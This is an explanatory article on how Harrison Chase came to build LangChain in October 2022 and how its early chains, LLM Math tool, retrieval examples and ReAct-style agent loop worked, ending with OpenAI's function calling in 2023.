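# Harrison Chase and the origin of LangChain

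## Why did Harrison Chase build LangChain?

LangChain is an open-source software package for building applications on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that continue whatever text they receive. Harrison Chase, a machine-learning engineer, released it for the programming language Python in October 2022, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It started as a side project, and Chase now runs a company named after it.

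Chase studied statistics and computer science at Harvard, and learned to code there mainly to do better sports statistics, according to Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain* (September 2023), the podcast interview in which Chase gave the fullest account of the package's origin. Chase then worked at Kensho, a financial-technology startup, from July 2017 to October 2019, and after that at Robust Intelligence, whose software tests machine-learning models, until January 2023 (dates from AI Engineer's *Harrison Chase*, a conference biography). According to TWIML AI's *Harrison Chase*, a podcast's guest profile, Chase led the team for entity linking (working out which company or person a name in a text refers to) at Kensho and the machine-learning team at Robust Intelligence.

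### What a developer had in autumn 2022

Developers used OpenAI's models in their programs through a completion API, a web interface that took one block of text and returned the model's continuation of it. OpenAI had no separate API for chat until March 2023.

The completion API kept nothing between requests. To build a chatbot, a developer had to write a program that stored every message, labelled each with its speaker, and sent the whole history as one block of text with each turn. The model only continued that text, so after the assistant's reply it might also write the user's next line unless the developer specified a piece of text at which it had to stop. Chase met this problem within a day or so of the release. The project's change log, in a mirror titled LangChain's *Commit Graph*, includes a note he wrote on 25 October 2022 about failing to find "a good way to enforce stop tokens"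 on models hosted by the company Hugging Face.

The model also had no access to anything outside its training text and the prompt, such as a company's internal documents or yesterday's news. In *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*, Goldman (2025) lists models' inability to search the web, query a database or call other software among the most pressing problems of the period. Models were also weak at arithmetic. When Chase mentioned to the Latent Space hosts that an early module dealt with maths, one of them said that "GPT-3 cannot do math", referring to OpenAI's model family at the time.

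The models had only recently become good enough for this to matter. Chase remembered trying the first version of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and thinking "cool, but it's not amazing", because it took a lot of work to get anything out of it. OpenAI then improved it, around February 2022 by Chase's guess, but publicized the change so little that Chase missed it at first.

Ordinary code around the model can fill all of these gaps. A program can keep the history, fetch the document or run the calculator, then put the result into the next prompt. In 2022 each developer was writing their own version of that code.

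Chat history can hardly be why Chase built LangChain, because the first version did not have it. Another mirror of the change log, also titled *Commit Graph*, shows that Samantha Whitmore contributed the conversation feature on 23 November 2022, a month after the release. The Latent Space hosts describe chat history as something LangChain handled "out of the box" and as a huge driver of its use, so it may well explain why people took up LangChain later.

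### The hackathon, the meetups and the side project

Chase's account begins with an employee hackathon at Robust Intelligence. Chase had heard that language models were getting good and wanted to try one. With a colleague named Will, who later joined LangChain, and two others, Chase built a bot that answered questions using the company's Notion documents and Slack messages. The bot used a technique now known as retrieval, in which the program looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt so that the model can answer from them.

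Chase disagreed when one of the hosts then suggested that LangChain was a response to how painful the bot had been to build. By then, Chase said, "I knew I was going to leave my previous job." Chase was trying to work out what to do next and went to a lot of meetups in August and September 2022. The image generator Stable Diffusion had just come out, so many people were interested in generative AI, but few were building things with language models yet. Chase talked to those who were, noticed "some common abstractions in terms of what they were building", and thought it would make a cool side project to factor them out, which in programming means moving code that several programs repeat into one shared place.

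Chase described the repetition more specifically in a spring 2023 talk, Arize's *Future of Agents with Harrison Chase, Founder of LangChain* (2023). Everyone used the same kinds of parts, with small differences such as whether the model came from OpenAI, Cohere or Hugging Face. A common interface would let developers swap one model for another. The applications people built from these parts also fell into two types. Some connected a model to outside data, such as a set of documents or a database. In others, the model chose what to do next.

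This is probably a fair picture of what Chase saw, but some of the details must date from later. The parts he listed in the talk include chat models, which OpenAI did not offer to developers until March 2023, and vector stores, which are databases that find passages by similarity of meaning. Chase told the Latent Space hosts that he hadn't expected so many vector stores to appear and didn't know how many the first release supported. By spring 2023, he was describing both the conversations that had led to the package and the package as it then stood.

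The people Chase met were mostly building startups, with products such as question answering over a customer's database. He could see the patterns in their programs but could not copy the code, which was private. The three ready-made modules in LangChain's first release therefore came from open-source or academic examples: NatBot, a web-browsing program by the investor Nat Friedman; LLM Math, which handed arithmetic to ordinary code; and self-ask, which came from a research paper and had the model break a question into smaller ones and search for the answers.

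This explains why Chase didn't mention meetups or a hackathon on LangChain's first page in the Python Package Index, the public catalogue from which Python programmers install software. Chase instead credited "a few projects seen on Twitter" and presented much of the early functionality as an attempt to recreate them. If the later account is right, Chase got the idea from private work and the code from public work, and thanked only the people whose work readers could look at.

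### The release of October 2022

The Latent Space hosts say Chase built and launched the package between 16 and 25 October 2022. He released it on 24 October and announced it in a Twitter thread the same day. The change log for the project's README, its introductory file, starts with an "initial commit" at 14:51 Pacific time that day.

That log covers only one file, so it doesn't show when Chase began writing the code. But his next edit to the README, five and a half hours later, is numbered 19. GitHub, the site that hosted the project, numbers proposed changes and reported problems in a single sequence, so eighteen items came before that edit. One person working quickly could get through eighteen in an afternoon, but it seems likelier that some days of work came earlier, which would fit the hosts' dates.

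The hosts describe LangChain's first commit as a light wrapper around Python's built-in function for filling blanks in a text. In other words, it was a prompt template, which is fixed wording with gaps that the program fills in before sending the text to the model.

Chase had almost no open-source experience beyond a small package for collecting basketball statistics. He took advice on how to present the project from a post on the discussion site Hacker News, which recommended a title, a line or two of description, and then installation instructions immediately after. The first package page follows this order, with the install command above the heading "What is this?".

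Under that heading Chase made the case for the package. LLMs let developers build things they previously could not, but "using these LLMs in isolation is often not enough". The real power, Chase went on, comes from combining them with other sources of computation or knowledge. Three aims followed:

- a comprehensive collection of the pieces a developer might want to combine;
- a flexible interface for joining those pieces into a single "chain";
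- a standard format for saving chains and sharing them.

Chase made the same pitch in the Twitter thread. LangChain (2023), the company's funding announcement from the following April, quotes his description of "a python package aimed at helping build LLM applications through composability", along with the first two aims. Composability here means that the pieces can be combined in different ways.

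Two of the sample questions on the package page show the weaknesses of a language model on its own. One is about the hometown of the reigning men's U.S. Open champion, and it calls for a search because a model's training text goes out of date. The other is how many of the integers from 0 to 99 are divisible by 8, and GPT-3 could easily miss the correct answer, 13.

The comprehensive collection was mostly an ambition. The page lists access keys for two model providers, OpenAI and Cohere, and for one search service. Chase (2024), in *LangChain's Second Birthday*, recalls that the package started with all the most popular model integrations, "a whopping 3!" The third was probably Hugging Face, which Chase added the evening after the release.

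### How Chase's tellings compare

Chase or the company gave the same basic account of LangChain's origin in April 2023, September 2023 and October 2025. The April 2023 announcement describes LangChain as a side project, begun "without any intention of building a company", that grew out of common patterns in how people approached problems. The September interview also mentions the common abstractions and the side project. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) again describes the patterns and writes of having "no grand plan" for the project.

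Chase also discussed LangChain's origin in a June 2023 podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Enabling LLM-Powered Applications with Harrison Chase of LangChain* (2023). According to a machine-generated summary that Video Highlight published under the same title, the hackathon bot was one source of Chase's curiosity, and he did not intend to start a company. The summary also attributes his preference for simple inputs and outputs to the engineering culture at Kensho, an influence the other accounts don't mention. It is weak evidence, however, because it misnames the package "Langton" in places and misdates its release to 2002.

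The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them trace back to Chase. Sequoia's *Partnering with LangChain* also describes the package as a nights-and-weekends project with no company in view, but Sequoia had invested in both Robust Intelligence and LangChain and presumably heard the story from him. The first package page is better evidence because it was written without hindsight. It reads like the page of a side project. Much of it consists of recreations of other people's work, and Chase admits that the examples are "probably the most user friendly documentation that exists".

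The differences are mostly small. In the spring 2023 talk, Chase described seeing the patterns while talking with "a bunch of friends" who were building things. In September 2023 and October 2025, Chase mentioned people at meetups instead, who could easily be the same people. The timing of the hackathon is less certain. Chase told the Latent Space hosts that it was probably before the launch, but struggled to remember the order of events. The hosts' written introduction is more definite and places Chase's first experiments with company data in early 2022. The date matters little, since Chase did not claim that the bot led to LangChain. The size of the first version is also a guess, which Chase gave in October 2025 as "800 line long?"

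Chase's statements about leaving Robust Intelligence conflict. In September 2023 Chase recalled already knowing, around the time of the meetups, that the job there was coming to an end. In October 2025 Goldman quoted Chase as saying, "I didn't know I was going to leave my previous job." Chase may have had a different moment in mind the second time, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile because the earlier one puts the decision before the release. The earlier account deserves more weight because Chase gave it less than a year after the events, in a long interview for which Chase had looked up the launch tweets, whereas the later one is a brief quotation in a news story. The earlier account also suggests that Chase, who was going to meetups to find the next thing, may have had no plan for a company but was not simply pursuing a hobby.

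Some accounts date the start of LangChain too late. Goldman puts it "just weeks after" the release of ChatGPT, and Huang (2025), writing for Sequoia in *LangChain*, puts it "right as ChatGPT was taking off". The package was public on 24 October, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The error misrepresents Chase's motive by making LangChain look like a response to ChatGPT. He was responding to a few dozen people at most (the number is a guess, but Chase remembered the scene as small) who were wiring up completion models by hand.

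Chase's stated purpose has also grown over time. In a post of 18 July 2023, reproduced in LunarCrush's *@hwchase17 Harrison Chase*, Chase wrote that there had not been enough "tinkering" with the technology a year earlier, and "That's why we started LangChain". Chase was announcing LangSmith, the company's commercial product for testing and running LLM applications, and the line about tinkering sets up a contrast with that product's purpose. By October 2024 Chase was describing the original goal as making it as easy as possible to build LLM applications "that reason". Neither tinkering nor reasoning is among the three aims on the first package page, where Chase promised a set of parts, a way to join them and a way to save the result.

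## How did a chain combine prompts, tools and retrieval?

A chain in LangChain is a sequence of steps that the developer fixes in advance, with data passing from one step to the next. A step can fill in a prompt, call a model or run ordinary software. The first release had only a few chains, all short enough to follow almost line by line.

### A prompt and a model

The simplest chain joins a prompt template to a model. In the example on LangChain's first package page, the template is "Question: {question}" followed by "Answer: Let's think step by step." The word in curly brackets marks a blank. The developer names the blank, picks a model and puts the template and model into an object called an LLMChain. When the developer gives that object a question, it inserts the question into the blank, sends the whole text to the model and returns the continuation.

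Chase's sample question was which team won the Super Bowl in the year Justin Bieber was born. Answering it requires knowing that Bieber was born in 1994 and that the Dallas Cowboys won the game played that January. The template helps because a completion model continues the text it receives. The template starts the answer with "Let's think step by step", so the most likely continuation works out the year first and then the winner. A model that gives a team name immediately has to combine the two facts without writing either down.

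LangChain does very little here beyond the string formatting that Chase wrapped in the first commit. The current code still has such a wrapper. According to LangChain's *formatting* reference page, it accepts values only by name, so a developer can't accidentally fill the blanks in the wrong order. An LLMChain would save perhaps a couple of lines for someone with one prompt and one model, but it is more useful as part of something larger.

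### LLM Math

LLM Math answers arithmetic questions by having the model write a Python program and then running it. Python is the tool here, meaning software that the model can call.

The prompt came from Twitter, where Riley Goodside, posting as goodside (2022), shared it on 10 September 2022. It began "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". Goodside copied GPT-3's code into Python by hand and pasted the result back. Goodside said the idea wasn't new, but that using plain instructions for it, without training the model further, possibly was. LangChain automated the copying and pasting with code that its *llm_math* reference page describes as "heavily borrowed" from a public program by Amjad Masad, the head of the coding site Replit.

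The package page asks how many of the integers from 0 to 99 are divisible by 8. LangChain's October 2022 code would handle that question as follows:

1. An LLMChain puts the question into the prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt asks for code if the calculation is hard and for a direct answer if it is easy.
2. The model writes a short program, such as `print(len([n for n in range(100) if n % 8 == 0]))`. (This line is illustrative.) It goes through the numbers from 0 to 99, keeps those that leave no remainder when divided by 8, and counts them.
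3. The model's text ends there, because LangChain has asked the provider to cut it off at the marker that introduces the program's output. Otherwise the model might carry on and make up an output.
4. LangChain strips the markers from around the code and passes the code to Python, which prints 13.
5. LangChain puts "Answer:" in front of the 13 and returns it.

If the model's text starts with neither code nor "Answer:", the chain stops with an error.

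Handing the sum to Python helps because a language model produces digits as it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Goodside wrote that GPT-3 could try to predict the result of a calculation, "but it would be wrong". Here the tempting wrong answer is 12, which comes from rounding down 100/8 or forgetting that 0 counts. The model's training data included many loops like the one above, so it can write another, and Python then does the counting exactly.

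The benefit is more obvious in LangChain's *LLM Math* notebook, where the question is what 13 raised to the power of 0.3432 equals. The model wrote one call to Python's power function, and Python returned 2.4116004626599237. GPT-3 probably wouldn't have gotten all of those digits right by itself.

But Python guarantees only that the calculation is correct. If the model had started its loop at 1 instead of 0, Python would have returned 12 just as reliably. In *L6-Agents*, a user of the DeepLearning.AI forum reported "quite a few errors" after trying LangChain's maths tool on several Grade 12 problems. One problem was about a student who must answer 2 of 3 questions in one part of an exam, 6 of 8 in another and all of a third. The hard part is working out what to multiply, since the arithmetic is only 3 × 28 = 84. The post mentions different types of error and gives no error rate, so it is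 only weak evidence of how often the model set a problem up wrongly.

LangChain's version also differs from Goodside's at the last step. Goodside gave the output back to GPT-3, which wrote the final answer. LangChain skips that second call, which saves money and removes a chance of miscopying the number, but the user gets the bare output instead of a sentence.

More seriously, running whatever a model writes can damage the computer. Goodside told readers to do it only in a security sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, because the prompt "will gladly delete your hard drive if asked". The LLM Math code runs the model's program without checking it first. A developer can switch on an option that prints the program, but the program still runs.

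### Retrieval

With retrieval, the software around the model gives it text rather than the result of a calculation. By 10 November 2022, LangChain's README included an example that searched a State of the Union speech for "What did the president say about Ketanji Brown Jackson". President Biden gave the speech in March 2022, after the training cutoff of OpenAI's models at the time, so they could not have answered from memory.

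The program first prepares the speech, which it does only once. It splits the text into pieces of up to about 1,000 characters. LangChain's *Data Augmented Generation*, a tutorial from 20 December 2022, explains that this is needed because the developer cannot put the whole speech into one prompt, and wouldn't want to, since only a few parts matter for any one question.

The program then gets an embedding for each piece. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The documentation of vexpresso, another search package, shows the embedding for a piece of this same speech, the passage where Biden announces a step taken with allies. The list starts -0.020, -0.032, 0.015 (rounded here). The numbers have no individual meaning and are useful only for comparing one text with another.

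The program puts the embeddings and their texts into a vector store. When a question arrives, the program computes an embedding for it too and asks the store for its nearest neighbours. One common measure is ordinary straight-line distance:

distance = √((q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + …)

where the q's are the question's numbers and the p's are those of a piece. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding had only two entries. If the question is at (0.9, 0.2), a piece about Jackson at (0.8, 0.3) and a piece about highways at (0.1, 0.9), then the Jackson piece is about 0.14 away and the highways piece about 1.06. The store returns the Jackson piece first. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the comparison works in the same way.

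The README example ends with the search. To get an answer, the developer gives the store and a model to a ready-made question-answering chain, which pastes the retrieved pieces into a prompt template. This last step of retrieval is the simplest chain again, with a longer template. An example template in a later tutorial, LangChain's *Vector DB Question/Answering*, has a blank for the pieces, another for the question, and an instruction to "just say that you don't know" when the pieces don't help.

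The later tutorial prints the four pieces that the search found, and only two of them refer to Jackson. The first is mostly about voting rights and the retirement of Justice Stephen Breyer, and gets to Jackson only in its last two sentences. The second begins "A former top litigator in private practice" and never mentions Jackson by name, because the split fell in the middle of Biden's description. The embedding search found it even though a search for the word "Jackson" would have missed it. Of the other two, one is largely about LGBTQ+ rights and the other about rebuilding roads and bridges. They appear because the store returns the closest pieces it has, even when they aren't close.

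In the December tutorial, the model still used both of the useful pieces. Its answer described Jackson as one of the nation's top legal minds, a former federal public defender and a consensus builder. In an earlier LangChain notebook, also titled *Vector DB Question/Answering*, the same question about the same speech produced only one sentence, about consensus and broad support. In one of the later runs, the model used only the first piece. All of these answers are faithful to the speech, but a user could not tell from the shorter ones how much was missing. Part of the variation probably comes from the model's randomness setting, which was at its default in these runs.

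Small choices in preparing the text also matter. The examples use no overlap between pieces. If each piece had repeated about the last 200 characters of the previous one, the second piece would probably have included Jackson's name. Chase told Latent Space in September 2023 that such settings affect results "in really subtle ways". By then, LangChain had about 15 ways to split a text, and Chase's team had built a page where developers could try them.

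Some questions can't be answered well by searching by meaning alone. Chase's example was a request for films about aliens from the year 1980. A search by meaning can look for films about aliens, but the year has to match exactly. LangChain later added a retriever that uses a model to split such a question, so that the database filters by year and searches by meaning only for the rest. Chase said it might be "one of my favorite things in LangChain, period".

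### Swapping one part for another

LangChain's revisions of the Jackson example also show how developers could swap parts. The README and the early notebook use FAISS, a search library that runs on the developer's own machine. The later tutorial uses Chroma, a different vector store. Switching stores changes two lines, the one that imports the store and the one that creates it.

This works because LangChain gives every vector store the same operations under the same names, whatever the product does internally. Each product needs its own integration, the code that translates between LangChain's operations and the product's. Samantha Whitmore wrote the integration for the search engine Elasticsearch, dated 8 November 2022 in LangChain's change log. Models work the same way. An LLMChain needs a model that takes text and returns text, and either OpenAI or Cohere can provide it.

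A developer could change databases easily but had to keep up with changes to LangChain's own commands. The three versions of the Jackson example create the question-answering chain in three different ways, and by the time vexpresso's developers used the chain, Python was printing a warning to switch to another class.

Chase wanted common interfaces because he believed there would not be "one model that rules them all". He expected different models to suit different uses, and developers to want to switch when a cheaper or better one appeared. In October 2025 he wrote that it was clear from the beginning that there would be many models to choose from. The early record supports this claim, since he was adding providers within a day of the release. Six months after the release, LangChain's *Announcing our 10m seed round led by Benchmark* (2023) counted more than 20 model providers or hosting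 platforms and more than 10 vector databases.

Many developers probably valued the option more than they used it. In the same September 2023 interview, Chase guessed that 90% of people used OpenAI, though he admitted he had made up the number, and said that anything he built would "absolutely start with" OpenAI too.

Chase also conceded that "Prompts don't really transfer." The standard interface let a developer swap models in one line and send the new model the same text, but that model may respond quite differently, so the developer may have to rewrite the prompt. The LLM Math prompt, for example, addresses GPT-3 by name, and the chain accepts a reply only if it starts with code or with "Answer:". A model that began with a friendly sentence would cause an error, even if the code after it was perfect. The chain also relies on cutting the model off before it makes up an output, which Chase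 had not managed to do reliably with the Hugging Face models.

### Was LangChain composable?

"Composability" was the main word in LangChain's first slogan, and it can mean two things. Developers can replace a part with another of the same kind, such as FAISS with Chroma, or they can connect parts in new orders and use the result as a part of something bigger. In September 2023 Chase said LangChain had "always been very good about interchangeability", but that the chains themselves had not been very composable.

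LangChain (2023) admitted the same in a post on 1 August, saying that "these chains weren't really composable". Developers could run chains one after another, which the post described as not "amazingly usable", or route a question to one of several chains. Chase called both methods clunky. The ready-made chains also contained a lot of custom code, so they did not all support the same features.

LLM Math, for example, combines two smaller parts, an LLMChain and a chain that runs Python, but it creates both inside its own code. A developer who wanted to check the model's program before Python ran it could not insert a step between them and would have had to rewrite the chain. The slogan was therefore true of how Chase built the chains, but much less true of what other developers could do with them.

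The August post announced a remedy, the LangChain Expression Language, which is a notation for writing chains. Its main symbol is the pipe, a vertical bar that programmers know from the command line, where it sends the output of one program into the next. The simplest chain becomes:

`chain = prompt | model`

In the post's example, the template is "tell me a joke about {foo}". The developer fills in the blank with "bears", the prompt passes the completed text to the model, and the model returns a joke about bear feet.

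The line does the same job as an LLMChain, but `prompt`, `model` and `chain` all have the same basic commands: one to run on a single input, one to run on a list of inputs, and one to return the output bit by bit as it arrives. Because the finished chain behaves like its parts, a developer can add another pipe to the end of it or put it inside a longer chain, which is composability in the second sense. The prompt is also visible, which partly answered complaints about hidden prompts.

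The timing suggests criticism played a part. Two widely read attacks on LangChain had appeared in July 2023. Chase said the company gave the work higher priority afterwards, though a colleague named Nuno had already done much of it.

Some of the company's users adopted the notation. LangChain's documentation from 2024 mentions unnamed people running chains of hundreds of steps in production. LangChain's current reference marks both LLMChain and LLM Math as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using them. It recommends replacing LLMChain with a pipe, `prompt | model | StrOutputParser()`, whose last part turns the model's reply into plain text. For LLM Math it recommends LangGraph, the company's later framework, and the tool-calling features that model providers have since built in.

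## How did the agent loop work, and how did it differ from a chain?

Chase uses "agent" to mean a program in which the model decides which steps to take and in what order. LangChain's agents worked in a loop in which the model named a tool, the program ran it, and the model got the result before naming the next one. A chain can call the same tools, but the developer fixes the order beforehand.

### Self-ask, NatBot and ReAct

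Two of the three modules in the first release already let the model choose the next step. Self-ask, which Press and colleagues published in October 2022, is the simpler one. The prompt in LangChain's code contains four worked examples. In one, the question is whether Muhammad Ali or Alan Turing lived longer. The example then gives a follow-up question about Ali's age at death (74), another about Turing's (41), and the final answer.

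When the model gets a new question after these examples, it usually writes its own follow-up question. LangChain has the provider stop generating at the words "Intermediate answer:", sends the follow-up question to a search engine, and pastes in the result. The model can then ask another follow-up question or give its final answer.

NatBot applied the idea to web browsing. Nat Friedman posted a demonstration on 29 September 2022, after spending a couple of days getting GPT-3 to control a browser. The program passes GPT-3 a text version of the page's structure (Willison, 2022, *30th September 2022*). Friedman found it hardest to shrink a page to fit in one prompt, and called the result "quite flakey" and "just a toy". One person who tried it replied that Walmart's site had blocked it as a bot in about five seconds. On the project's code page, *natbot*, Friedman asked for improvements, starting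 with a better prompt.

LangChain added ReAct soon after these first modules. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an agent that has a context c at each step t, consisting of everything it has observed and done so far. It picks its next action from a set A, which might include searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges that set:

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, so the model may also write any text it likes. The paper calls such a text a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only joins the context, which becomes (c, thought), and so influences what the model writes next.

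Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, without training it further. The prompt had six handwritten examples for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for Fever, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
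|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority of 21 reasoning-only answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then the majority vote if ReAct gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than plain reasoning and also worse than asking directly for the answer. It helped on Fever, where a small factual detail can decide the verdict. The combinations did best of these methods, but systems trained for the tasks scored far higher, at 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on Fever.

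The ReAct paper also examined 200 of the HotpotQA runs to find out what had gone wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of the failures with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures.

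ReAct did much better on interactive tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its best prompt completed 71% of 134 games. The best prompt without thoughts completed 45%, and BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, completed 37%. ReAct's average over six prompts was lower, at 57%, but even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat both rivals. In WebShop, a simulated shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with about 29% for earlier trained systems and 59.6% for human experts.

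There is some doubt about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, not to mixing thoughts with actions. Even substituting synonyms in the examples affected the results. The objection is plausible for ALFWorld, because Yao and colleagues drew the examples for each type of task from that same type. Its implications for LangChain are less clear, because LangChain's general agent used no worked examples. ReAct's scores also don't transfer directly to that agent.

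### From single modules to a general agent

Self-ask could only search, and NatBot could only browse. On 7 November 2022, Chase announced a more general tool with version 0.0.8. In the post, which LunarCrush reproduces, he promised "Dynamic zero-shot composition of multiple chains", where "zero-shot" means without worked examples. A developer could plug in Google, Wikipedia, a database or a Python interpreter "just by telling the router LLM (in English) when and how to use them".

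LangChain's early code for this loop credits MRKL, a May 2022 design for combining a language model with other software. But the code's labels (thought, action and observation) come from ReAct.

In *Routing Chains*, a notebook dated 21 November, Chase (2022) described applications that need "potentially an unknown chain that depends on the user input", but he did not yet call the new program an agent. The Latent Space hosts date LangChain's agents to November 2022, which is right for the mechanism, although the name was not yet settled.

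"Routing chain" was also an accurate name. In the code, the whole loop was a type of chain, because it accepted a question and returned an answer like any other. Chains could also serve as tools inside the loop. *Custom Routing Chains*, a design note from the same month, defines a tool as a function that takes text and returns text, and most of LangChain's chains fitted that description. Chase's calculator tool, for example, was the LLM Math chain.

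### The loop on the U.S. Open question

An example on the first package page used self-ask to find the hometown of the reigning men's U.S. Open champion. In October 2022 the champion was Carlos Alcaraz, from El Palmar in Spain. The trace below shows how the general agent would handle the question, using LangChain's labels but illustrative model wording and search results.

1. The program builds a prompt that lists each tool with a description, such as "Search: useful for searching", and gives the format for replies. It adds the question and ends with "Thought:".
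2. The model continues the text. It writes that it needs to find the champion, then "Action: Search" on one line and "Action Input: reigning men's U.S. Open champion" on the next.
3. The provider cuts the text off where the model starts to write "Observation", so the model can't make up the search result.
4. The program reads the last two lines, finds the tool called Search and runs it on the input.
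5. The program appends "Observation:", the result (Carlos Alcaraz) and a new "Thought:", and sends the whole text back to the model.
6. The model writes that it now needs Alcaraz's hometown and names another search. The program runs it and appends "El Palmar".
7. The model writes "Final Answer: El Palmar, Spain". The program recognises the label and returns the rest of the line.

That makes three calls to the model and two searches. A developer could have written a chain for this question but, unlike with an agent, would have needed to know in advance that it took two searches, with the second built from the result of the first. In the November notebook, Chase used the same loop to raise the age of Olivia Wilde's boyfriend to the power of 0.23. The model searched for the boyfriend (Harry Styles), then for Styles's age (28), and then chose the calculator, which returned about 2.152.

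The documentation also shows the U.S. Open question going less smoothly. In one self-ask run, printed in a LangChain guide to loading agents, the search returned a list of past winners beginning with Stan Wawrinka in 2016, so the model had to work out which one was current. A later run, in LangChain's *self ask with search*, dates from after Novak Djokovic's 2023 victory. The agent looked up the champion and gave "Novak Djokovic" as the final answer instead of his hometown. The program could not detect the error because the reply was in the right format.

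### What a badly formatted reply did

Like LLM Math, the early agent accepted a reply only if it was in exactly the right format. Suppose that after the first search the model had written "The champion is Carlos Alcaraz, so I should find out where he grew up" and stopped there. A person would know what to do next, but the program would look for "Action Input:" at the start of the last line, fail to find it, and end with an error message that includes the words "something has gone terribly wrong".

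The program checked only the last two non-empty lines, so it would break on a database query spread over several lines or a correct final answer with a second paragraph. If the model output a tool name that wasn't on the list, the program would fail when it looked it up.

Later versions could recover from some of these errors. Deepak S V's change, described in *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, sends the model a message such as "Invalid Format: Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:'" so that it can try again. The note mentions gpt-3.5-turbo, one of OpenAI's chat models, in particular as not following the format. In the JavaScript version, the agent still stops with an error unless a developer turns on these retries, according to LangChain's *Handle parsing errors*.

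An agent could also have the opposite problem and fail to stop, because the early loop had no step limit. If it kept repeating the same search, it could run until it filled the space available for the prompt or the developer interrupted it. A later version of LangChain stops after 15 steps by default, which is probably more than questions like the U.S. Open one need. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, and fewer than 1% of the runs that reached a correct answer used all seven.

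### Chase's SQL example

Chase usually explained the difference between chains and agents with a database example. LangChain had a ready-made chain for answering questions using SQL, the standard language for database queries. Chase told Latent Space in September 2023 that the chain finds the relevant tables, has the model write a query, runs it, and returns the result or a summary.

Any of those steps can go wrong. The user may only have typed "hi", which leaves nothing to query. The chain may give the model the wrong tables, or the model may write a query that the database can't run. For example, if a company stores each customer's join date in a column called `signup_date` and the model guesses `created_at`, the database rejects the query. A simple chain has no step for handling the error, so it fails or passes the error on to the user.

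When a query fails, an agent can add the error message to the prompt as an observation. The prompt then contains both the failed query and the reason it failed, so the model can look up the column names and write another query. The agent can also run several queries for one question, or none if the user only says hello.

This depends on the tool returning the error as text. The early loop did not catch errors from tools, so a tool that crashed would have crashed the agent too. An agent also gets no warning when a query runs but counts the wrong thing.

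Chase named two costs of agents in the same interview: they are "uncontrollable and expensive". The expense follows from the way the loop works. Every call resends the prompt along with all the earlier steps. If the first prompt has P tokens (the pieces of words that providers charge for) and each step adds s more, then n calls send

nP + s × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With invented but reasonable values of 500 for P and 150 for s, one call sends 500 tokens, four calls send 2,900 and fifteen send 23,250.

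Chase therefore advised developers to start with a chain and see where it fails. If its queries keep missing the relevant data, the developer can let the model make several queries at that point and leave the other steps fixed. One of the hosts rephrased this as adding a "reasoning node" to a chain. Chase agreed that agents could call chains and chains could contain agents. Developers should also limit how long an agent can run and record what it does.

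### Should every chain be an agent?

Chase had sounded much keener on agents in the Arize talk in April 2023. He said that everything people thought of as an API call or a chain "should really be an agent", and called this "probably my hottest take". But earlier in the talk he had said that most agents, unless very narrowly focused, were "more cool Twitter demos than anything else".

These two statements are consistent if the first describes where software should end up and the second describes what worked that spring. In both April and September, Chase said the reason for wanting agents was that they handle unusual cases. For document search, Chase guessed in April that a plain similarity search covered "like 60 or 80" per cent of what was needed, and wanted an agent for the rest. The September advice to start with chains repeated what Chase had already told the Arize audience, that chains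 were "a really good place to get started" because they are easy to understand.

Still, "everything" was an exaggeration. The September advice gives no reason to replace a chain that answers a company's questions reliably, but by the April remark that chain would be unfinished. Chase made the April remark at the end of a conversation and called it a hot take, so the September advice is the better guide to what he would have told a developer to build.

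Chase attributed the gap between demos and useful products mostly to the quality of agents rather than their speed. He thought agents weren't good enough because developers couldn't easily see what was going on inside them. This explanation suited Arize, which hosted the event where he gave it and sells tools for inspecting AI systems. It also suited Chase's own company, which launched a similar product, LangSmith, that July. Poor visibility was probably only part of the problem. Some of the failures above came from the model and the text format, and a developer could see exactly what had happened without being able to prevent it.

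Chase told the Arize audience that ReAct-style agents suited focused questions that took perhaps one to four tool calls. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two agent programs that were popular that spring, took on open-ended goals such as increasing the user's wealth. LangChain's ReAct agents put every earlier step back into the prompt, so an open-ended goal would eventually make the prompt too long. AutoGPT and BabyAGI stored steps in a longer-term memory, and BabyAGI also kept a list of tasks that it updated after each task.

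### From text parsing to tool calling

OpenAI removed much of the need for text parsing on 13 June 2023, when it released function calling. The developer describes the available tools in the request, and a model trained for the purpose can return a structured object with a tool's name and inputs. For the first step of the U.S. Open question, it might look like this:

`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "reigning men's U.S. Open champion"}}`

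The program no longer has to find an instruction in the last two lines of a paragraph, and a query can span several lines without causing errors. Chase released LangChain support the same day and wrote that it was probably time for "a new type of agent". In September he told Latent Space that output parsers, the code that extracts data from a model's text, "used to be kind of important". They still mattered for models from other providers.

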